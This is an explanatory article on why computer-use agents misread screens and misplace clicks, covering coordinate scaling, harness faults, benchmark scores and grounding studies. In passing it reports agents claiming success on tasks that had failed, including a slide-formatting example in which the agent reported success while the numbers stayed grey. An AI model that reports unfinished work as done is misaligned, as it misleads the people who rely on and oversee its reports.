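# How computer-use agents misread screens: errors with buttons, charts, bounding boxes and form state

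## What does a computer-use agent see and do, and where can errors enter?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer models for this work, and many open-source projects build agents on such models. These agents are appealing because much office software has no programming interface that would let another program file an expense claim or look up a figure, but an agent that can use a mouse and keyboard can in principle use nearly all of it.

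Seeing and acting also introduce errors of their own. A text-only language model receives its characters intact, but a computer-use agent works from a picture of a program, which can differ from the program it is changing. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such mismatches in 40 open-source agents, using the versions current on 1 January 2026. It distinguishes the agent's state (the screenshots, past actions and reasoning available to the model) from the environment's state (the windows actually open, the control that has keyboard focus, whatever is still loading). It defines an interaction failure as a mismatch between the two that the agent's tools fail to prevent.

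Suppose an employee asks an agent to look up the third-quarter travel total on a dashboard, enter it in an expense form, date the claim 5 October, tick the box that confirms the receipts, and press Submit. The dashboard shows the total, $48,200, as one bar in a chart. Vendors already sell agents for this sort of job. Anthropic's product announcement *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* lists filling in a form and pulling numbers from a dashboard among the tasks a user can hand over.

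### The loop

A computer-use agent consists of a vision-language model and a harness. The model takes images and text as input and produces text, including screen coordinates. The harness is the program that takes screenshots, carries out the model's actions and returns the results to the model. The model has no direct connection to the dashboard or the form.

A turn begins when the harness sends the model the employee's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness turns this into an input event for the browser or operating system, much like the event a physical mouse would produce. It then sends back a new screenshot, and the model proposes its next action. The cycle runs until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches its turn limit. OpenAI's and Google's developer guides, both titled *Computer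 use*, describe the same cycle with small differences. For example, Google's recent models attach a short statement of intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination."

The model may see screenshots less often than this outline suggests. In the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model can return several actions at once, such as clicking the Amount field, typing 48200 and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. The model gets no screenshot between the click and the typing, so if the click misses the field, the digits go wherever the keyboard focus is. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts instead, which can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. A script can take many actions before the model sees the screen again.

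The reply to an action doesn't contain much information either. After a click, Anthropic allows the harness to return just a text such as "OK", which confirms only that the harness ran the click. In OpenAI's interface, the status "completed" on a computer call means that the model has finished writing the call, but nothing has happened on the screen yet. To check whether the form now contains 48200, the model usually needs another screenshot, which it must read correctly.

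### From a screenshot to click(840, 612)

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so a large screenshot may have to be shrunk first. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for Claude. The model covers an image with patches of 28 × 28 pixels and uses one token (the unit in which a language model processes its input) for each patch. On Anthropic's standard tier, an image may use at most 1,568 tokens, and neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches, so it has to be reduced to 1456 × 819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560. Anthropic's servers shrink most images themselves, but for computer use they reject oversized screenshots, so the harness has to resize them.

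Other models shrink screenshots less. Claude models on the high-resolution tier allow up to 4,784 tokens per image, so they can process the same screenshot at full resolution. GPT-6 Astra, which divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, also processes it at full resolution unless the developer requests low detail.

Shrinking a screenshot removes detail, and small controls have little detail to lose. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a tick box 16 pixels wide on a 4K display. In a 1280 × 720 screenshot, the box is about 5 pixels wide and covers roughly 3% of a single patch. The tool therefore includes a zoom action that lets the model request one region of the screen at full resolution.

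The model writes each action as text in an agreed format, with a name and, for a click, two numbers. Written compactly, click(840, 612) means a click 840 pixels from the left edge of the image and 612 pixels from the top. Turning a description such as "the Submit button" into that position is called grounding. The resulting command contains the position but not the button's name, so the click goes to whatever is at that point when it arrives. The numbers refer to the shrunken image, so the harness has to click at about (1108, 807) on the real 1920 × 1080 screen. Google instead uses a 1000 by 1000 grid, which the harness stretches to fit the screen.

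### Accessibility trees and the DOM

Some agents get more than pixels. A browser turns a web page's code into the DOM, an internal tree of the page's elements. It then uses the DOM to build an accessibility tree, which lists the page's controls for screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud to blind users. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each entry: name, description, role (such as button or link) and state. Desktop programs can expose similar trees. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, the desktop tree includes each control's bounding box, the rectangle that marks its place on the screen. The benchmark also gives agents the clipboard contents and the titles of all open windows.

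The accessibility tree is shorter than the DOM because much of the DOM matters only for visual presentation, as Boxhall, Gash and Kearney explain in *The Accessibility Tree*. This matters for a model with limited room for input. Shao and colleagues found one browser agent that converted whole pages to text and could insert more than 530,000 tokens into a model with a limit of 128,000.

An agent that has a tree can specify a control instead of a point on the screen. Playwright, a browser automation library, lists a button as "Submit" with a reference such as e12, and the agent asks for a click on e12. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* also lets the model set a form field directly, for instance by giving a tick box the value "true". A reference still works if the page layout shifts, but it expires when the page's structure changes significantly.

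A tree can also supply control state, meaning a control's current condition, such as its value or whether it is ticked, selected or enabled. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *TACTILE* that a screenshot can show the word "Send" but usually does not make clear whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or which control will receive keyboard focus. People infer such things from shading and habit, and a model that has only the screenshot must infer them too.

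Liu and colleagues warn that real applications often expose trees with missing, outdated or misleading entries. Dashboards, for example, may draw their charts on a canvas, an area that a script paints directly. The tree often has no useful entry for a canvas, so Anthropic advises falling back on coordinates there. In the expense errand, the agent might fill in the whole form by reference and still have to read $48,200 from the screenshot. Screenshots can also omit things. Some dropdown menus belong to the operating system rather than the web page, and Anthropic notes that a capture of the browser's viewport leaves them out, so the agent appears to fail at a menu that its screenshot didn't show.

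Developers have not settled on a single type of input. Of the 40 agents that Shao and colleagues examined, 58% used screenshots alone, 15% used structure alone and 27% combined them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because every platform can supply them. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs the same tasks with different inputs, including a screenshot with numbered labels drawn over the controls, to show the effect of the input. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the choice of input determines what an agent can know and verify, and what it can trust enough to act on.

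### Where the expense claim can go wrong

Errors can enter at five points: reading the screen, locating the target, acting, timing, and reading the result.

The agent may read 48,200 as 43,200, or read the second quarter's bar by mistake. OpenAI says its vision models may struggle with graphs with varying colours or line styles. The agent may also miss what is out of view. SeeAct, a web agent in Shao and colleagues' collection, failed to find a table column that it could have reached by scrolling sideways, concluded that nothing matched, and stopped. A misread total is especially hard to notice, because the agent can complete every later step correctly and the form will still accept the wrong amount.

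Once the agent has the right number, it still has to find where to enter it. If the form has a "Save draft" button next to Submit, or two date fields, the model may choose the wrong one. It may also choose the right control but place the click a few pixels outside it, which is easy to do with a tick box.

A click on exactly the right pixel can have the wrong effect. Shao and colleagues open with the example of UI-TARS-desktop, a desktop agent asked to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where the send button was, but its own small, transparent status window covered the button. The operating system delivered the click to that window, so the message was never sent. Errors in expense forms can be less obvious. A date field that puts the month first will record 05/10/2026 as 10 May, even if the agent meant 5 October.

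The screen can change while the model is working out its response. During this delay, called the observation-to-action gap, a banner may load and push the form down the page, so a click that would have been right a moment earlier misses its target. The Submit button may also be visible but disabled while the page checks the amount. After the click, the harness may capture the screen too early. According to Shao and colleagues, the agent framework cua reported key presses as successful before the operating system had finished redrawing, so the next screenshot still showed the old screen. Google's sample harness waits up to five seconds for the page to load and then one more second, which is a reasonable guess but can be too short for a slow page.

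Taking a screenshot can itself change the screen. In computer_use_ootb, another agent from the same collection, each screenshot closed the dropdown menu that the agent had just opened. The agent reopened the menu, took another screenshot, and repeated this loop indefinitely.

The agent then has to read the outcome. After it presses Submit, the page may show a confirmation or the same form with a small red note beside the date. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without explicitly checking. An agent that overlooks the red note reports the claim as filed when it wasn't, and one that overlooks the confirmation may press Submit again and file the claim twice.

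These errors are harder to tell apart in a log than in theory. Suppose the trajectory, the recorded sequence of screenshots, reasoning and actions in one attempt, shows click(840, 612) and then an unchanged form. The agent may have chosen the wrong point, the harness may have converted the coordinates incorrectly, another window may have received the click, or the button may have been disabled. The click may also have worked, with the screenshot taken before the form changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the screenshot-and-click method itself, which combines three decisions into one: which control the agent means, which input to send, and what would count as success.

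If the employee gives the same task to a text-only system, they paste in the quarterly figures and ask for the wording of the claim. The system can misunderstand the request, for instance by adding up the calendar year or counting client dinners as travel. But it receives the figure 48,200 as characters, and the employee can read its answer before anyone files anything. A computer-use agent can misunderstand the request in the same way, but it can also understand the request, repeat it back correctly, and still file a claim for $43,200 dated 10 May.

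## How often do these agents fail, and at which step?

The failure rate depends mostly on how long the task is and what counts as finishing it. In August 2026, the best model failed about one in seven desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. In December 2026, the top entry on a public leaderboard of longer tasks, most of which take a person more than an hour, left more than half unfinished.

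### Short tasks and long tasks

The short tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary programs on a real operating system. It has 369 tasks, though the *OSWorld* site from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong lets evaluators leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. A typical task takes an agent about 30 steps, and the agent either passes or fails. XLANG Lab collected about 300 reported issues with the benchmark and then released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified.

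Scores on the repaired version roughly doubled in a year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows Claude Sonnet 4 as the best general-purpose model of July 2025, with 43.9%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026 without an accessibility tree or the ability to run code. A week earlier, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an agent framework that could run code, had reached 90.2%. People succeed at 72.4% of the tasks, according to the technology site Future Humanism (2026), and GPT-5.4 passed that in March 2026 with 75%. Each top entry comes from a single run, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

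*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, presents 108 much longer tasks. One is a harder version of the expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide through an old reimbursement portal, find the correct amount among messy receipts, and match it against bank and email records. A new email arrives halfway through and changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, averaged 318 steps per task.

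### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are different measurements

Each OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether a field holds the right value at the end. Most are automatic checks of files and application states, and a language model judges the rest. Graders can be wrong, which is the subject of *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), but the larger source of confusion is that the same checkpoints yield two different scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the share of credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then:

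partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent passed 26 each time, its partial score would be 96% and its full completion rate would be zero. If the missed checkpoint were the amount on an expense claim, the full completion rate would be the more useful measure. The research group Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart of the benchmark to show how many tasks an agent finishes outright.

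In June 2026 the best result was from Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, reports a partial score of 72.6%, which is not comparable with the 20.6% for full completion. Even the two partial scores come from different sets of tasks, because OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access.

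| Model | Reported | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108 tasks, June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not given | 72.6% | 82 offline tasks, August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | On the board in December 2026 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Release not stated |
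| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | On the board in December 2026 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Release not stated |

The Opus 5 figures come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Both entries are for the model at maximum effort, but they differ by 13 points, with no explanation given. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark scores, attributes the lower one to a run by Snorkel AI. The Fable 5.1 figures also come from Steel.dev, which warns against comparing scores across benchmark releases because the August release changed both tasks and grading. From these figures, the best full-completion rate is probably between 30% and 45%.

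The board has no OSWorld 2.0 scores for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It lists their pass rates as 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which agents can also use a terminal and write code.

### "Solved" and "far from solved"

The case for calling computer use solved rests mainly on results from short tasks. Several models now beat the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, and the best agent is less than ten points short of a perfect score. OpenAI also cites its simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says GPT-6 Astra handles the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment".

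*OSWorld 2.0* describes frontier agents as "far from solving" long professional tasks, and argues that high scores on short ones overstate progress. Besides the 20.6% result, it cites a drop in completion as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. More reasoning mostly increased partial credit. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task and had a partial score of 49.5%, while Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many and scored only about five points higher.

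Of the tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 70%), and 44% were hard (an average below 30%). The hard ones included closing a pop-up that moves and checking an edited video by eye.

The June verdict is already out of date, because the best full-completion rate has risen by at least half and may have doubled. It is now fair to call the two-minute tasks "solved", but not the long ones. If an agent processes ten long claims and gets only four entirely right, an employee who doesn't know which four still has to check all ten.

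### How small errors add up

High scores on short tasks and low scores on long ones can come from the same error rate. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, any error ruins the task, and the agent never recovers. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then pⁿ. For 318 steps:

0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04, or about 4%

0.999³¹⁸ ≈ 0.73, or about 73%

An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes only about one task in 25. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would raise that to nearly three in four.

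The same calculation can also estimate reliability per step from a completion rate. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in a run that averaged 318 steps per task. Under the same assumptions, that implies a reliability of about 99.4% per step, or one fatal error about every 160 steps. An agent with that reliability would finish 83% of 30-step tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the leading agents of June 2026 scored 79–83% on the original OSWorld. The match is partly luck, because the tasks differ in more than length, but it shows that the two scores are consistent.

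The assumptions are wrong in both directions. Real agents can recover, for instance by clicking again after missing a button, and some steps can hardly go wrong, such as waiting, which made up about 14% of the actions in the June tests. But errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the travel total at the start will carry the wrong number through every later step. The agents also spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Task length doesn't explain every failure either, since the moving pop-up task is short but hard.

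### Which step goes wrong first

Researchers have to go back through the trajectories to find where a task went wrong, because a score doesn't show it. *CUADebug*, an anonymous paper, reports a manual review of 184 failed OSWorld attempts. For each attempt, annotators worked backwards from the visible failure to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, then gave that mistake one label.

Of the 184 failures, 110 (60%) were attributed to reasoning and control, such as ignoring a constraint or misjudging progress. Another 36 (20%) began with misperception, such as missing or misreading something on the screen. In 25 cases (14%), the agent had settled on an action but carried it out on the wrong target or in the wrong way. The remaining 13 (7%) came from the environment, the tools or the benchmark.

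Wrong targets and mishandled actions caused 9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made 125 of the attempts, but 27% for Qwen 3.5, which made 30. All the models in this sample are much less capable than those of late 2026, so these percentages may have changed.

One case shows why the annotators had to work backwards. An agent was asked to turn the faint slide numbers in a presentation red. In the second step, it tried to select the text, but its single click selected the surrounding frame instead. It kept formatting for many steps and reported success, but the numbers stayed grey. The final screenshot shows the grey numbers but not the early click that caused the failure.

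Diagnosing the original error helps an agent succeed on a second attempt. When agents resumed failed tasks from an earlier point, they completed 13.89% of them with only the history of the first attempt, and 29.90% when they also received a diagnosis from the paper's automated debugger. But on the Claude attempts, the debugger's best version chose both the same step and the same type of error as the humans in only 19.6% of cases.

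### Four kinds of failure, and a remedy that moved them around

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, counted every kind of error in a task instead of only the earliest. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and sorted its errors into four kinds:

- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the goal or the next step, or assumes that a failed action worked.
- Visual state misunderstanding: it misreads the screen, for instance by taking a closed dropdown menu to be open.
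- Hidden operation blindness: it doesn't find a command that is out of sight in a menu or behind a keyboard shortcut.
- Grounding error: it chooses the right target, but its click or drag misses.

The study used 316 tasks from OSWorld, 50 from WebForge (a benchmark of browser tasks), and recorded screenshots from AgentNetBench, where each action was judged separately. An automated judge assigned the labels. A task could receive several labels, so the rates add up to more than 100%.

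On OSWorld, the judge found cognitive failures in 82.6% of tasks, misread screens in 73.1%, undiscovered operations in 67.1% and missed clicks in 27.5%. Undiscovered operations rank third, although Choi and colleagues call them the dominant problem there. On WebForge, missed clicks affected 70.0% of tasks and undiscovered operations only 8.0%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to web pages having many small targets and few hidden menus. On AgentNetBench, the most common error was misreading the screen, at 45.1% of actions.

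The judge's instructions were to calculate these rates over all tasks, including successful ones. The agent completed only 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks, so a cognitive failure rate of 82.6% means that practically every failed task got that label, which does little to distinguish one failure from another. The judge may also have mislabelled many cases. In *CUADebug*, which used other models and categories, no automated debugger agreed with the human annotators on even the broad type of error more than 61.3% of the time.

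Choi and colleagues then gave the agent a memory of recorded tasks. At each step, it received examples that resembled its current situation, including full screenshots. They also tried cropped images showing only the area where the recorded action had taken effect. A fuller system they tested, AGMem, combines these crops with a narrower search for relevant examples and a detector that steps in when the agent seems to have gone wrong.

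| Memory on OSWorld | Tasks completed | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Missed click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped images | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots made the agent slightly better at understanding the task and the screen, but worse at finding hidden commands and hitting its targets. Overall, it completed about seven more tasks out of 316, which could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that the extra screenshots help the agent orient itself but also fill its input with irrelevant buttons and windows.

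Missed clicks may also have risen because the agent chose the right target more often. The judge counts a click as missed only if the agent had chosen the right target, so better choices create more chances to miss. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, the agent goes to the wrong menu. With full screenshots, it identifies the correct icon in the sidebar but clicks beside it. The label changes from a wrong choice to a missed click, although the agent has got closer to finishing.

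AGMem reduced all four kinds of error on OSWorld. Misread screens fell most sharply, from 68.3% with crops alone to 32.3%. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower search, but AGMem added the error detector at the same time, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. On WebForge, the agent completed 2.0% of tasks whether it had no memory, full screenshots or AGMem.

The hand-labelled failures and the OSWorld rates both suggest that agents misjudge what to do more often than they miss a button they have correctly chosen. *OSWorld 2.0* reaches a similar conclusion from stronger models, whose main problems were dropping constraints, overlooking new information and failing to check their work. Working through a screen can still contribute to errors of judgement. Choi and colleagues classify assuming that a failed click worked as a cognitive failure, but an agent can make this mistake only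 if it has to click on things.

### Faults in the harness

An agent can also fail when the model chooses the right button and writes the right command, because the harness may parse the command incorrectly, send it too early or return an old screenshot. In autoMate, an open-source agent, the harness scrolled 500 pixels when the model had requested 200. A better model might notice that the page had moved too far, but the harness would still have the bug.

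Shao and colleagues looked for such faults in their 40 open-source agents. They began with about 2,000 issue reports from the projects' GitHub pages and narrowed them to 208 candidates. For closed issues, they examined the developers' discussions and fixes. They turned the open ones into 62 tasks and ran each task 20 times. They confirmed 99 faults. They then checked the other 39 agents for each fault and counted every case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335 confirmed failures.

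The paper groups the failures by three root causes. In 26.3%, the information the tools gave the model about the interface was missing, wrong or outdated. In 55.5%, the software went ahead with a step that was invalid, premature or unproductive, such as typing into a field that had stopped responding. In 18.2%, the tools reported a status that no longer matched the program's state, for instance by reporting success before the screen had changed.

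Of the 335 failures, 119 (36%) produced wrong behaviour without a crash, exception or other signal that would have stopped the run. In the expense errand, for example, the harness could enter the date in the wrong field and continue to Submit, and the log would show a normal run.

The total is a count of confirmed faults, so it doesn't measure how often an agent fails in use. It also can't show whether harnesses cause more failures than models, because Shao and colleagues selected cases where the tools were at fault. Searching every application for each known fault gives more weight to faults that many projects share. Faults are still common, as 90% of the applications had at least two types.

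Benchmark scores depend on both the model and the harness. In the June tests, *OSWorld 2.0* ran Claude Opus 4.7 once with a single action per step and once with several. Full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, a difference of about five tasks. The step limit also affects scores. On OSWorld-Verified, Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100.

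Because harness faults are in ordinary code, developers can look for them before running the agent. Shao and colleagues built a checker that searches the code for missing safeguards, for example where a tool reports success without looking at the screen again. On 20 further applications with 112 known faults, it found 86 of the faults and raised 64 false alarms. It did worst on faults whose missing safeguard involved several parts of the program, including clicks aimed at the wrong place and actions sent before the interface was ready.

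## Why does an agent click the wrong button, or miss the right one?

Suppose the agent clicks "Save draft" instead of "Submit" on the expense claim. Two different errors could explain that click. The agent may have chosen "Save draft", perhaps because it mistook saving a claim for filing it. Or it may have chosen "Submit" but given coordinates 60 pixels too far to the left.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which describes a second model trained to catch an agent's mistakes, uses the term "semantic error" for cases where the agent aims accurately but chooses the wrong control, such as "Sign Up" when it needed "Log In". Counts of failed tasks often combine these errors with bad aim. *CUADebug*, for example, has one label for both wrong coordinates and wrong elements. Tests on single screenshots separate the two better, because the researchers know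 where the right control is.

### How a model writes a position

A model typically writes a click's coordinates one token at a time, with no pointer to adjust. The format varies between models. In the prompts reproduced in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), UI-TARS-1.5, an open model for operating software, has to write its coordinates between special box markers. GTA1, another open model, gets the image's height and width in its prompt and returns a single point.

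In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) had to handle three coordinate conventions across 19 models: pixels, fractions from 0 to 1, and a grid from 0 to 1000. Confusing them can put a click far from its target. On the grid, 500 means halfway across the screen, but 500 pixels is only 13% of the way across a screen 3840 pixels wide.

Shrinking the screenshot makes small errors in the model's coordinates bigger on the real screen. If the harness reduces a 3840 × 2160 screen to 1280 × 720, every length falls to a third, so an icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide. An icon centred at (3000, 900) on the real screen is then centred at (1000, 300) in the image. If the model writes (1005, 300), it is off by five pixels, and the harness multiplies the coordinates by three and clicks at (3015, 900). The icon ends at 3012, so the click misses it. To hit this icon, the model has to be within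 about four pixels of the centre in the image it receives.

### Right position, wrong conversion

A click can also miss when the model gives the right position but the harness converts it incorrectly. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that had this problem. The agent started from template code that treated the model's coordinates as pixels on a 1920 × 1080 page, but the API was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440 × 810 before the model received it. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended x and y coordinates.

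Such a miss grows with the target's distance from the top left corner. A click at three quarters of the right coordinates is off by a quarter of that distance, so the agent would seem to work near the corner. In the expense form, where the model's (840, 612) should become (1108, 807), a harness that didn't convert the coordinates would click 268 pixels too far left and 195 too high.

Han found the fault by looking at where clicks fell. Of 1,312 clicks in one run, none was to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. A test image with six markers then confirmed the scaling. After the fix, clicks on three targets that had missed by 122–189 pixels landed within 1–5 pixels. The agent solved 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8. That version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent repeating itself until it ran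 out of steps.

The same fault can distort benchmark scores. In a test by Jahin and Parvez, GPT-5 answered (662, 541) for a target on a 3840 × 2160 screenshot that spanned x = 1774 to 2113 and y = 1586 to 1618. That answer is far from the target, but multiplying it by three gives (1986, 1623), which is five pixels below it. They concluded that OpenAI's servers had shrunk the image, and began resizing images themselves so that they could convert the answers to the original scale. About 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers on that benchmark needed conversion, as did 1,297 from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

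Horizontal and vertical positions may need different scaling factors. For Claude Opus 4.6, *ComponentBench* resized a 1280 × 720 screenshot to 1024 × 768, so its harness had to multiply horizontal positions by 1.25 and vertical ones by 0.9375. Using 1.25 for both would turn a vertical position of 700 into 875, which is off the bottom of the screen.

Shao and colleagues found two more coordinate faults in open-source desktop agents. In Clevrr-Computer, the tool that gives the model the screen size always reports 1920 × 1080. On a 3840 × 2160 display, a model relying on this figure would place the centre of the screen at (960, 540), which is the middle of the upper left quarter. The figure is correct on a 1920 × 1080 display, so a developer using one would never notice the fault.

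The other fault is in UI-TARS-desktop, where two components round differently. JavaScript's standard function rounds 840.5 up to 841, but Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, which gives 840. Both round 841.5 to 842, so the results differ only on some exact halves, and then by one pixel. That hardly matters for a normal button, but it could matter for the thin divider between two table columns.

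### Small targets

*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests clicking in ten medical image viewers, which have crowded toolbars and nested menus. It sorts targets into small, medium and large by the share of the screen they cover. A tick box 16 pixels wide covers about 0.012% of a 1920 × 1080 screen.

The MedSPOT benchmark has 216 tasks, most of which take two or three clicks, and it stops scoring a task at the first wrong click. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got the first click right in 16.5% of tasks. MedSPOT labels near misses, far misses and confusion within toolbars separately, which helps to distinguish clicks that missed the intended target from clicks aimed at the wrong one.

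Size matters partly because models process images in patches, and a tiny icon shares its patch with whatever surrounds it. The 24-pixel icon from the example above, once shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, covers about 8% of one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped targets by how much of a patch they covered. Across eight models, clicks hit 7% of targets smaller than half a patch, compared with about 60% of targets that covered at least one patch.

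One example from Fu and colleagues suggests that GPT-6.1-Sol can recognise a target it can't hit. The model missed a 23-by-23-pixel icon called "Chip planner" in all three attempts, but hit it all three times when the researchers enlarged the same screenshot by 50%.

A higher screen resolution doesn't necessarily help agents click accurately. *UI-CUBE* (2025) ran its tasks at 1024 × 768, 1920 × 1080 and 4K, and found more grounding errors at higher resolutions. Agents sometimes needed to explore less because more of the interface fitted on the screen, but they did worse overall. Simply changing the resolution can also cause errors. *AgentHijack* (2026) shows UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicking beside its targets after such a change.

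### The same icon in 1,600 places

Some models are also worse at clicking in certain parts of the screen. *SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pasting icons into ten large screenshots at each position on a 40 by 40 grid. The icons came in three formats: plain, with a label, and with text inside. Each model had 30 trials per position, or 48,000 in total. The instruction and the icon stayed the same, so differences between positions should come mainly from location.

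All five models tested had "blind zones", parts of the screen where accuracy dropped sharply, and these differed from model to model. Qwen3-VL-32B was less accurate in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were less reliable towards the right, where many forms have their Submit button.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the maps predicted errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of real professional software. For each model, they compared targets inside the weakest fifth of the grid with targets outside it.

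| Model | Grid positions with accuracy below 80% | Average accuracy at those positions | ScreenSpot-Pro, outside weakest fifth | ScreenSpot-Pro, inside weakest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2% | 70.5% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 19.5% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.3% | 66.5% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8% | 64.8% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0% | 47.4% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

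Li and colleagues also moved the real targets, to check whether the ones in blind zones were just harder to click. They shifted each screenshot so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross a blind zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than one point. This is good evidence that location itself affects accuracy.

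Uneven training data is a plausible cause of blind zones, since menus and toolbars cluster in certain parts of the screen. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out some screen positions. On a test covering the whole screen, the model scored 94.4% when they left out a range of horizontal positions and 95.3% when they left out a range of vertical positions. Accuracy fell to 77.4% when they left out a single region defined by both ranges. This shows only that gaps can produce blind zones, because the models with such zones mostly had private or mixed training data.

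Extra training examples in the weak areas helped a little. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro after ordinary fine-tuning on click data, 60.4% when the training targets were moved to random places, and 61.5% when they were moved into the blind zones. The study tested only five models, all open and with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may have smaller blind zones or none.

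### "Nearest" and "same row"

An instruction often identifies a control by its neighbours, such as the tick box in the same row as the taxi receipt. Jahin and Parvez tested seven such relations with 994 questions, arranged in pairs. The two questions in a pair share a screenshot and a reference element but use different relations, such as "nearest" and "farthest", so they have different correct answers. A model that always clicks the most prominent element can get at most one of the two right.

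Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.5%. People chose the right element 96.9% of the time on a checked subset, but they only had to pick between two marked boxes, a much easier task.

Across all 19 models, most clicks missed both the correct element and its counterpart from the paired question. The last column counts only the clicks that hit one of the two.

| Relation | Right element | Counterpart | Neither | Right, if either was hit |
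|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest / farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Same row / same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Left / right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above / below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Inside / outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |
| Visible / hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
| First / second in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |

For "nearest", the models that hit either element usually hit the right one. For "inside" and "visible", they did no better than chance. The 73% for "same row" is unreliable because it drops to 53% if clicks close to an element count as hits.

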